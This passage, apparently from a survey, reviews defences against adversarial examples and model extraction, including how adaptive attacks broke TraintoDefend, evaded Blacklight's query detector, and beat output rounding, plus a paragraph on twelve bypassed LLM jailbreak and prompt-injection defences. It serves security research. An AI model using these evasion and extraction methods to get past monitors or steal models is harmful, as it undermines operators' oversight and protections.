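Small networks do much worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two methods that reach about 81% or 82% accuracy on unaltered images and about 50% on attacked ones. Harder datasets also lower the scores. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 75.13% of unaltered images and 44.78% of attacked ones.

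Training against one-step attacks instead of ten-step attacks saves time, but it can fail without any sign in the training loss. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but loses almost all its resistance to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one strong one-step method avoided this failure only half the time. With an added guard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided it, and the small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45%. Slower training has a milder version of the problem. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then fell.

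Larger models and more data seem unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. People also scored only about 90% in their small study, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original label. On such tiny photographs, a change of 8/255 can make a horse stop looking like a horse, so a perfect score would require a network to give some answers that people would consider wrong.

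### Alterations outside the bound

A limit of 8/255 excludes an attacker who changes one pixel by nine levels. The sticker in the smoothing example shifts pixels by half the brightness range, about sixteen times the limit, so a high score on the standard test is weak evidence that a model can withstand the sticker.

Robust accuracy falls quickly as the permitted change to the input grows. For a small CIFAR-10 network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

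The attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested such an attack on models including several trained for the 8/255 limit. On robust CIFAR-10 models, the attack could alter 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, it succeeded in 455 cases that the standard set of few-pixel attacks missed, but failed in 263 cases where the standard set succeeded. A tester who ran only one of the two would have overestimated the models' resistance. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard models with attacks that measure the size of an alteration in three ways, and concluded that a test with only one measure can hide a model's worst failures.

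### Defences that only hid the gradient

A white-box attack such as PGD follows the gradient of the loss. Some defences make this gradient useless to the attacker but leave the harmful alterations in place, an effect called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Suppose the road-sign network rounds each brightness level to the nearest multiple of 16 before reading it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded level the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Larger changes still cross a rounding boundary and can fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while calculating the gradient, then put it back to check the result.

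In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looked for gradient masking in nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attackers, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially. They found no gradient masking in adversarial training, which was one of the other two defences.

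Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry re-tested thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them. By then, defenders had generally tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but those attacks were too weak. Some maximised a quantity that did not track whether the model was fooled, and others left out part of the defence or concentrated on a part that mattered little.

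These counts are not failure rates for training-time defences in general, because many of the defences worked by transforming the input or adding randomness while the model ran, and the thirteen were not a random sample. The studies do show that defenders' own tests proved little at the time, even when published at a leading conference.

### How testing has changed

In 2019 Carlini and others published a checklist for evaluating defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds, and checking that each attack has run long enough to reach full strength. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, automates part of this. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest harmful change, and Square Attack,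 which alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. Hiding the gradient does not stop Square Attack, because it never uses the gradient.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well. Auto-ART checks for this before the main test, with a threshold of 15 percentage points for the difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, the two PGD versions found every failure that the full set of four attacks found, which is consistent with the absence of gradient masking. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a separately derived attack matched AutoAttack's results on adversarially trained networks, which gives further support.

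*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications for almost every defence its developers tested. The following CIFAR-10 results, all at 8/255, come from the leaderboard in late 2020, when it still included several methods that had failed.

| Defence | Correct on unaltered images | Correct after AutoAttack |
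|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Clustering training (ClusTR) | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularization | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Manifold regularization | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Adversarial training, as published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Strongest model at the time | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Four of these methods protected hardly any images that an ordinary network would not. The 2018 version of adversarial training was a partial defence that kept 44% of the images safe, within a few percentage points of what its developers had reported.

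A good AutoAttack score may overstate a model's robustness, because AutoAttack runs the same way against every model. The maintainers of RobustBench describe adaptive evaluations, which tailor the attack to each defence, as valuable but too time-consuming to standardise. They restrict which models may enter the benchmark, partly to keep out defences that merely disrupt gradients, and invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

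### Recovering a network's exact parameters

Researchers have also tried to train networks to resist a form of model extraction that recovers a network's actual parameters instead of training an imitation. The attack exploits the ReLU neuron, a common building block that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive or 0 if it is not. The slope of the network's output changes only at points where a neuron switches on or off.

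A small example network has two inputs and two neurons. Neuron A has weights 1 and 3, neuron B has weights 1 and 2, and the output is twice A's value plus B's. While only B is on, the output has a slope of 1 along the first input and 2 along the second. When A also switches on, the slopes rise by 2 and 6, twice A's weights, to 3 and 8. An attacker who finds this switching point and measures the slopes on either side learns the ratio of A's weights. The attacker doesn't need to know the factor of two, because the next layer can make up for it. The attacker repeats this for every neuron in the first layer, works out which side of each switching point is the "on" side, and moves to the next layer.

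*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats model extraction as a form of code-breaking. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who can choose the inputs. The paper argues that it would be surprising if neural networks were secure against such attacks, since their designers do not consider them.

### TraintoDefend and the 48-hour tests

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed what they called the first defence against this attack. They wanted neurons in the same layer to switch together. If A and B switch on at the same moment, the slopes jump from 0 and 0 to 3 and 8. The ratio is then about 2.67, which is neither A's ratio of 3 nor B's ratio of 2. To bring the switching points together, their method, TraintoDefend, penalises differences between the neurons' weights during training:

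loss = task loss + λ · Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in a layer. wᵢ and wⱼ are their lists of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For A and B, the sum is (1 − 1)² + (3 − 2)² = 1. Kurian and Aysu argued that protecting the first layer is enough, since the attacker needs it to get at the second. The defence adds no computation when the trained network answers a query, so it is strictly a training-time defence.

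The experiments covered 13 small networks, seven trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and six on random data. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours to extract the unprotected versions. It failed to extract the protected versions within 48 hours, a longer limit than the 36 hours used in earlier work. Accuracy on the digits changed by less than one percentage point, and rose in three of the seven networks.

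There was already reason to be cautious about Kurian and Aysu's defence, because they tested it by running the existing attack without adapting it to the defence. They also acknowledged that their method "does not improve the theoretical security" of a network, because the time and number of queries an attack needs still grow only polynomially with the network's size. They said that the method made the attacker's search harder in practice.

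The paper's probability estimate is less reassuring than it looks. It measures how often a random input would turn on one neuron of a pair but not the other, which the paper treats as enough to separate the two. For the most dissimilar pair in one network, the defence reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. But by the formula for repeated guesses, 2,000 independent random inputs would still have about a 97% chance of including at least one such input. That is far fewer than the 5.65 million queries used in the attack on the unprotected version of the same network.

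### The re-test

In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested the defence with an attack designed for it (*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*). They used the code and protected models that Kurian and Aysu had released, and first checked whether the neurons really switched together.

Similar neurons can still switch at slightly different points. For example, if neuron A switches at 0.5000 along some line of inputs and neuron B switches at 0.5010, a probe that compares two points 0.01 apart may cross both switching points. A probe that compares points 0.0001 apart, on either side of A's switching point, crosses only that one. Wu and colleagues showed that a short enough probe always separates two neurons unless their switching points are exactly the same. If the switching points coincide for every input, the two neurons have the same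 weights and bias up to a common factor, and the attacker can reuse one neuron's recovered values for both.

They then measured this on six protected MNIST networks, with about 1.6 million probes at each of five sizes. No probe of size 10⁻⁴·⁵ or smaller crossed the switching points of two first-layer neurons. At 10⁻⁴, 15 probes did, all in one network. At 10⁻³, the number ranged from 19 to 10,385 per network. The neurons had become more alike but seldom switched together at the scale that mattered, so the assumption behind the defence was wrong.

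The original attack had failed for another reason. It measures weights at many switching points and then groups the measurements that seem to belong to the same neuron. It treated two measurements as a match if enough of their weight ratios agreed, and for a network with 784 inputs, ten were enough. The penalty had made such matches common between different neurons. A single false match merges two neurons' measurements into one group, and in each of the four protected networks for which Wu and colleagues report the grouping, false matches linked every neuron in the first layer. The protected network with 64 neurons per layer had 50,074 false matches, while the ordinary networks had none.

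Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with SimBreak, which compares all the weights that two measurements share and checks that the biases also agree. First-layer recovery rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, and the largest relative error in a weight was about one part in five million. They had not changed the protected networks. The outputs had contained the information throughout the 48-hour tests, but the attack program had sorted it incorrectly.

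The result covers recovery of the first layer, up to scale and sign, in small, fully connected networks with at most 64 neurons per layer. Recovering that layer removes the barrier that protected the later layers, but Wu and colleagues did not report extracting the complete networks.

They also let the attacker submit any list of numbers as an input and see the complete numerical output, as Kurian and Aysu had. The test included no query filtering, rate limits, altered outputs or monitoring, so it shows that the training-time defence fails alone, but not that a service with such controls would lose its model. In Kurian and Aysu's experiments, the attack on even the smallest unprotected networks took about 655,000 queries, which would take a single account nearly 18 years at 100 queries a day.

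Restricting inputs to ordinary image files might also help. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these files cannot represent a change smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004, which is much larger than the probes that separated the neurons. Neither team tested this restriction, and an attacker might find a way to use larger steps, as researchers have for services that round their outputs.

### Safeguards of language models

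Published safeguards for language models have also done badly against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero.

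Retraining can remove a model's safety training once its weights are public, and several groups have proposed safeguards meant to survive this. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined some of these safeguards and found that the original evaluations could easily make a safeguard look more durable than it was.

Publishing the weights does less damage to adversarial training against evasion than to a language model's defences against producing forbidden output. A person who wants that output can get it from a downloaded copy with the defences removed. But removing the protection from a downloaded copy of the road-sign network leaves the network in the car as robust as before. The robust accuracy figures also already assume an attacker who can see the weights.

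### What partial protection is worth

A defence that sometimes fails can still be useful, though it is much better at protecting a specific target than at preventing every error. At a robust accuracy of 75%, an attacker who needs a network to misclassify one particular photograph has about a three in four chance of failing, if the photograph is typical and the alteration stays within the bound. An attacker who can use any photograph needs to try only about four on average.

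Defenders also argue that it is worthwhile to make attacks harder. TraintoDefend slowed the published attack from less than four hours to more than two days, by which point it had still not finished. That delay disappeared when Wu and colleagues described a better matching rule, which later attackers can copy without repeating the research. The protection from adversarial training has lasted longer. Attackers have known about the method for years and have good software for testing it, but within the stated bound they still fail on most images against the strongest models.

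Language models may also make the first successful attack take less work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built a program that uses a language model to attack published defences without human help. It broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. With a stronger model, it broke 21% of the defences from real code. These results date from early 2025, and more capable models would probably break more of the defences.

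## Laboratory tests of limits on outputs and queries

Wu and colleagues broke TraintoDefend using exact numerical outputs and unlimited queries, but a service need not offer either. In laboratory tests, coarser outputs have usually made attacks slower or less exact without stopping them. Query caps seriously hinder attacks that need millions of queries, as long as new accounts are hard to get, but they don't seriously hinder attacks that need only a few hundred. Detectors that look for similar queries performed almost perfectly in early tests but later failed against attacks designed to evade them.

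### Rounded scores

The mildest limit on outputs is to round them. The attack that recovers a network's parameters compares outputs at inputs that lie very close together, and rounding removes the differences the attack measures, which can be as small as 10⁻¹¹.

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT class project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested output rounding on small ReLU networks. With N bits of precision, the service rounds its outputs to multiples of 2^(1−N), so the steps are about 0.0000000005 at 32 bits and about 0.008 at 8 bits. Without extra rounding, the published attack succeeded in eight of nine trials. At 32 bits it failed in all nine, although the rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion.

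They then adapted the attack to compare inputs that are further apart. Rounding can hide the small change in output between two nearby inputs. A ReLU network's slope is constant between the points where its units switch on or off, so the attack can measure the same slope over a longer distance, where the change in output is large enough to show up after rounding.

| Bits kept | Average change to the output | Published attack | Adapted attack |
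|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 16 | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | about 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

At 18 bits, the adapted attack still succeeded in five of six trials. The standard for success was loose, since a copy qualified if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about one part in 10,000. Rounding therefore prevented the attacker from making an exact copy, but the attacker could often still make a usable one.

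Noman and colleagues concluded that 8 bits are safe, with a loss of accuracy that many customers would accept. But the six trials in the table all used networks with one hidden layer. When the team tried a network with two, the adapted attack produced a copy with an error of about 11% at 8 bits, and it failed only at 4 bits. This was a single run, but until somebody repeats it, a defender cannot treat 8 bits as safe for deeper networks.

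The adapted attack also needs many queries, 7.7 million at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits for a network of only about 3,300 parameters. At 100 queries a day, 7.7 million would take one account 211 years. The team suggests combining rounding with rate limits. Rounding at random instead of always to the nearest step would help less than it seems, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers.

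For simpler models, the effect of rounding depends on the type of model. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, and an attacker can use a group's exact score to identify it. Rounding gives several groups the same score, which makes them harder to tell apart. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded scores to three or four decimal places, their attack on some classification trees did much worse. Rounding made no difference for trees that predict a quantity. Rounding to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attack, but the attack still did far better than one that used only labels.

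### Labels without scores

A service can go further and return only the most likely label, but this makes it less useful to honest customers. For example, a firm that has a person check every photograph with an uncertain label can no longer identify those photographs.

Withholding scores does not reliably prevent copying. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two published attacks on undefended image classifiers. Both attacks start without any photographs and generate their own queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack that used scores produced a copy with 87% accuracy after 20 million queries, and the one that used only labels reached 85% after 8 million. On CIFAR-100, the copy made from labels was more accurate, reaching 73% after 10 million queries, compared with 59% after 200 million for the copy made from scores. Labels cannot contain more information than the scores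 they come from, so the difference must come from the attackers' methods, which mattered more in these tests than whether the service returned scores.

Labels alone can also be enough to recover a network's parameters. Wu and colleagues cite several attacks published since 2024 that do this by examining the boundary where the label changes. They take these attacks, together with the results on rounding, as evidence that making outputs less precise does not generally prevent parameter recovery.

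Membership inference does not need scores either, because a model's label for a training example tends to stay the same when the input changes slightly, such as by a shift or some added noise. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues used this to infer membership about as well as earlier attacks that had scores. They broke several defences that hide or distort scores. The only defences that held up were differential privacy and strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights), both of which are applied during training.

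These early label-only attacks needed many queries per record, so a cap on queries would have slowed them. In 2024, Yuefeng Peng and colleagues introduced OSLO, in which the attacker does most of the work beforehand on surrogate models. OSLO needs one query per record, compared with about 6,000 for earlier label-only attacks. A customer limited to 100 queries a day could therefore test 100 records a day.

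### How many queries attacks need

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, measured how many queries it takes to fool a classifier protected by Blacklight, a detector described below. Their counts are in the first four rows of the table and include the queries used to get past the detector. The percentages are the share of 100 test images on which the attack succeeded, and the counts are averages over those successes. The figures for linear models come from Tramèr and colleagues, and those for copying a CIFAR-10 network come from Cheng and colleagues. The figure for recovering parameters comes from the 2020 attack, as Noman and colleagues report it.

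| Attacker's aim | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, CIFAR-10 | 218 (93%) | 145 (81%) | 3 or 2 days |
| A chosen wrong label, CIFAR-10 | 1,540 (99%) | 1,294 (98%) | 16 or 13 days |
| Any wrong label, ImageNet | 173 (84%) | 1,006 (93%) | 2 or 11 days |
| A chosen wrong label, ImageNet | 10,551 (100%) | 27,620 (50%) | 106 or 277 days |
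| Copy of a linear model | about 40 | about 2,050 | 1 or 21 days |
| Copy of a CIFAR-10 network | 20 million | 8 million | 548 or 219 years |
| Parameters of a network with 100,000 of them | about 3 million | no figure | 82 years |

The two columns of query counts are only roughly comparable, because attacks that use scores and attacks that use labels limit the size of an alteration in different ways. Hiding the scores seems to have helped on ImageNet, where an attacker without them needed about six times as many queries to cause any wrong label, but it made little difference on the small CIFAR-10 images.

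A cap of 100 queries a day gives an operator days or months to notice an evasion attack. Copying a neural network under that cap would take longer than the useful life of any model. Copying took so many queries partly because the attackers had no photographs of their own, and an attacker with a suitable collection usually needs far fewer. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would cut all these times to a tenth.

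Some attacks succeed before any cap takes effect. In one of Feng's tests, an attack that used the classifier's scores fooled it on 33% of CIFAR-10 images, with successful attacks averaging only two queries. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 25% of images, also averaging two queries. An operator cannot stop such attacks by counting queries, but a training-time defence could make them succeed less often.

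A low cap also causes problems for customers. A car that uploaded one frame a second would use up its hundred queries in less than two minutes.

### Caps and the price of an account

An attacker using a thousand accounts instead of one would need 80 days to make the 8 million queries for copying a CIFAR-10 network. Feng and colleagues point out that fake accounts cost attackers very little, so some defenders no longer rely on measures that treat each account separately.

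Identity checks make accounts more expensive, which should deter copying more than evasion. Suppose, using invented prices, that a check raises the price of an account from 10 cents to $20, and that each account can send 100 queries a day. An attacker who wants to send 20 million queries within 30 days needs about 6,700 accounts, which would cost about $670 without the check and about $133,000 with it. An attacker who needs 1,006 queries in a single day to fool the ImageNet classifier once needs only 11 accounts, which would cost $1.10 without the check and $220 with it.

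Charging for each query has much the same bias. At the price of $0.0001 mentioned earlier, the 20 million queries cost $2,000 and the 1,006 queries cost 10 cents. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries needed to get past the detectors they tested would cost between $1 and $18 at online services. Charging may be more useful for identifying accounts that share a card, so that the operator can apply one cap to all of them.

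There is little public evidence on how well such checks work. Lee simulated a language-model provider and assumed that payment, identity checks and regional restrictions filter out most low-effort abuse, leaving a few percent of accounts malicious. The simulated copying campaigns used about 12 accounts on average, and when the provider suspended some, the more capable attackers moved the work to the rest. Some campaigns reported in 2026 used thousands of accounts.

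Operators can also require extra computation from clients. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Adam Dziedzic and colleagues made clients solve a puzzle before they could read an answer. A common puzzle is to find a number whose hash, a scrambled code calculated from it, begins with a set number of zero bits. The client must search by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the server can check the solution in one step. They made the puzzle harder for queries that revealed more information about the model. This increased the computation needed for an extraction attack by up to 100 times, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as much.

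Opening more accounts does not avoid the puzzles, because each answer requires solving one. But the puzzles get harder only for queries that reveal more than usual, so an attacker with ordinary-looking photographs may have to do about as much work as a customer. Proof of work is a weak obstacle to evasion. At one second of work per query, 1,006 queries take 17 minutes, and even at 100 seconds they take little more than a day.

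### Searching past queries for similar ones

Many evasion attacks send hundreds of slightly different versions of one photograph, because the attacker needs to see how each change affects the answer. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced stateful detection, which identifies attacks by this pattern. In their system, a neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The system measures the average distance between a new query and its 50 nearest neighbours among the account's earlier queries, and bans the account if the distance is too small. Since it searches each account separately, an attacker can spread similar queries over many accounts to try to avoid detection.

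Blacklight closes this gap by keeping one record for all accounts. For each image, it does the following:

1. Round the brightness values to coarse levels, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. Cut the image into short overlapping runs of pixels, 20 values long for CIFAR-10.
3. Turn each run into a hash. Identical runs get identical hashes.
4. Keep 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint and compare it with the stored fingerprints.

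With Blacklight, the service refuses to answer a query if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier query. Searching for matches takes about the same time however many hashes are stored. Blacklight's developers expected operators to clear the stored hashes once a day. They calculated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each clearing.

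In early tests by Feng and colleagues, six standard attacks on three image datasets all had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. Apart from the quick successes described above, randomly rotating, shifting and resizing each query seldom helped the attacker, because changes large enough to avoid a match also made the answers less useful.

### Re-tests of stateful detection

An attacker learns from each refusal that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues designed an attack strategy that uses this information to keep later queries different enough to get an answer. They gave attackers up to 100,000 queries per image and left the detectors running throughout. For every combination of detector and dataset in their main comparison, at least one of the adapted attacks succeeded on 99% or more of the images. Changing the detectors' settings did not restore the protection.

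Attacks were less successful against Blacklight when the attacker wanted a chosen wrong label on ImageNet and received no scores. They succeeded on only half of the images, after an average of about 28,000 queries or more. With scores, attacks with the same aim succeeded on 100% of the images. Combining coarser outputs with detection may therefore give partial protection where neither is enough alone, though further improvements to the attack might remove that protection.

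Stateful detection can also mistake honest users' queries for attacks. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. Successive stills look much alike, and they caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. On ImageNet, the averages over five attacks were as follows.

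| Detector | Attack queries caught | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, settings tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| The new detector | almost 100% | 6% |

The new detector adds a check on the model's scores. During an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score for the original label tends to drift, whereas the scores for stills from a fixed camera should vary independently. Once the detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it tests for correlation between successive scores. On average, it identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Most of the attacks in the earlier table need more queries than that to succeed, but the detector would still miss an attack that needs only two.

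The assumption about harmless scores may not hold for a moving camera. As a car approaches a stop sign, the score for "stop" could rise steadily, which might look like an attack. Even a 6% false-alarm rate would be a burden if attacks were rare. If one query in 1,000 belonged to an attack, the operator would get about 60 false alarms for each real one. A service with fewer camera streams should have a lower false-alarm rate.

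Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstands Feng's attack strategy, but that strategy tries only to avoid similar queries, not to disguise the pattern in the scores. Blacklight also did well until someone designed an attack for it, so an outside team needs to test the new detector by trying to evade both checks.

### Behaviour over a whole session

An operator can also judge a whole session by the number of requests, their timing, or whether several accounts share a device. Lee trained a detector of this kind on artificial sessions.

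Lee measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The detector gives every session a suspicion score, and the operator flags all sessions above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious sessions that the operator flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.03 in this test, which is the share of sessions that were malicious.

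Lee scored the same detector against three sets of labels. The last column gives recall at a threshold that flags 1% of the sessions labelled harmless.

| Labels | Sessions marked malicious | AUPRC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99% |
| Confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80% |
| Held by the operator day to day | 1.47% | 0.313 | 38% |

Most of the difference comes from missing labels. Suppose 322 of 10,000 sessions are malicious, and a perfect detector flags exactly those. If investigators have confirmed only 70 of the 322, the other 252 correct flags count as false alarms, and measured precision is 22%. In the simulation, only 10% of the sessions in which an attacker was copying the model received a label, typically after about 90 days. The operator's everyday labels also contain mistakes, such as honest accounts labelled malicious because an overly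 strict rule suspended them. When the detector correctly doesn't flag such an account, its measured recall falls.

An operator whose detector scores 0.313 cannot tell whether the fault lies in the detector or the labels. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of sessions, including some that nobody has flagged, would give a better estimate of the detector's performance.

Even with true labels, 23% of the sessions flagged at the 1% threshold belonged to honest users. This share would be higher if attacks were rarer. If only one session in 1,000 were malicious, 91% of the sessions flagged by the same detector would belong to honest users.

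Identifying the type of attack in a session was harder. The detector ranked copying sessions well, but a rule that picked the most probable category almost never chose "copying", because about 97% of sessions were harmless. A rule with a separate threshold for each category found many more copying sessions. In the simulated data, a copying account and a busy honest user make similar numbers of requests per session, about 33 and 25, and differ mainly in how regular and varied their requests are.

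The synthetic data cannot show how well the detector would work on real traffic. Lee built habits such as frequent requests and broad topic coverage into the simulated attackers, and the detector then relied heavily on those habits. Lee does not settle how circular this makes the result. Each attacker uses only one type of attack, and Lee set the labelling delays by hand. Some simulated attackers respond to rate limits and suspensions, but none uses knowledge of the finished detector to adjust its behaviour, so the test is not adaptive.

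### Answers that are hard to learn from

Many defences against extraction look for queries that differ from ordinary data. Cheng and colleagues argue that this approach is increasingly unreliable, because companies train models on large public collections of images and an attacker can send similar images as queries. Their defence, MISLEADER, treats all queries alike. It replaces the original model with one that gives ordinary users nearly the same answers but is hard to imitate.

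During training, the program repeatedly trains a pretend attacker's copy on the defended model's answers to altered training images, for instance cropped or recoloured ones. It then adjusts the defended model to reduce

(difference from the original model) − λ · (difference from the copy).

The first difference is measured on ordinary training images, and λ sets the weight given to resisting imitation. The developers train three such networks with different architectures, and the service averages their outputs for each query. The protection comes mostly from the networks' parameters, but the service has to run all three networks.

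The defence did not reduce accuracy for honest users in the tests. On CIFAR-10, the defended service labelled 95.5% of images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the original model.

| Dataset and attack | Copy of the undefended model | Copy of the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with scores | 87% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 85% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, with scores | 59% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, labels only | 73% | 56% |

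By comparison, adding random noise to the scores reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy only from 87% to 84%.

The large reductions in the copy's accuracy when attackers use scores overstate the protection. An attacker who receives scores can discard everything except the top label and use the label-only attack, which produced a copy with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fewer queries. The defended model still has to give honest users the right label, and an attacker can train a copy on those labels. The defence therefore realistically lowers the copy's accuracy from about 87% to 71%, or by less if a better attack exists. Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

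## Laboratory tests of isolation and system architecture

Query caps and detectors need a server between the attacker and the model. A phone app that reads road signs offline has no such server, and the phone's owner has the parameter file. To keep the parameters secret, the developer needs a protection in the phone itself that hides the model from the phone's owner.

In laboratory tests, isolation barriers have protected only what was completely behind them. When designers hid only part of a network, attackers could copy it almost as easily as an unprotected one. In language model applications, a barrier written in ordinary code can provably stop a manipulated model from taking certain actions, but it cannot stop the model from giving a wrong answer.

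### Networks split between protected and ordinary hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware shields from all other software and, in principle, from the machine's owner. Intel, AMD and Arm sell processors with one. If an entire image-classification network runs inside, the owner can submit a photograph and read the label but cannot see the parameters, which reduces an attacker's white-box access to black-box access.

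The drawback is that a neural network runs more slowly in the protected area than on the graphics processor that normally runs it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite a slowdown of up to 50 times, which would turn a delay of 20 milliseconds into one second. Many designers therefore protect only part of the network and leave the rest on the graphics processor, assuming that the exposed part reveals little.

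Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five published designs, each of which protects a different part of the model. Their attack relies on the fact that developers often start from a public network and continue training it on private data. The attacker downloads a public network with the same architecture, overwrites its parameters with the exposed ones, and trains the result on a few labels obtained by querying the protected model. The attacker made fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier. In the last column, random guessing would score 50%.

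| Part inside the protected area | Accuracy of the copy | Membership guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 70% |
| The last layer | 88% | 65% |
| The first four layers | 94% | 67% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 90% | 59% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 93% | 53% |
| The ReLU layers, with the other layers disguised | 92% | 70% |
| The whole network | 20% | 50% |

All five designs left the network almost as easy to copy as if it had no protection. Disguising the exposed weights hardly helped, because the attacker could compare them with the public network and recover 95% of them. The design that put a random 20% of layers in the slow area protected well against membership inference in this case, but it put more layers there than the other designs did.

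Protecting a larger share of a model makes it harder to copy, but developers cannot easily tell how much is enough. Zhang and colleagues protected AlexNet, an older network, starting from the last layer and working backwards. They had to protect the whole network to get the full reduction in copying on CIFAR-10, but only 39% of the computation to get it on another set of photographs.

They traced the problem to splitting the network after training. Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so whichever part the designer later leaves outside the protected area contains some of what the network learned. Their own design, TEESlice, splits the network before this training. The public network stays outside and never changes, while small added parts learn from the private data and run inside the protected area. Against TEESlice, the same attack produced a copy of ResNet-18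 with 31% accuracy, and membership guesses were no better than chance. They report that TEESlice has less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier designs.

These results assume that nothing leaks from the protected area. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that side-channel attacks can extract data from it, but they did not test such attacks. The 20% accuracy for a fully protected network also depends on the attacker making fewer than 500 queries. A phone's owner can make far more, unless the developer finds a way to count queries inside the protected area.

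### A model that needs a credential

Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) found in *LymphNode* that an attacker who received scores from an undefended CIFAR-10 network made a copy with 43% accuracy after 1,000 queries and 85% after 50,000. Their defence, also called LymphNode, lets anyone query the network but gives useful answers only to programs with a secret key.

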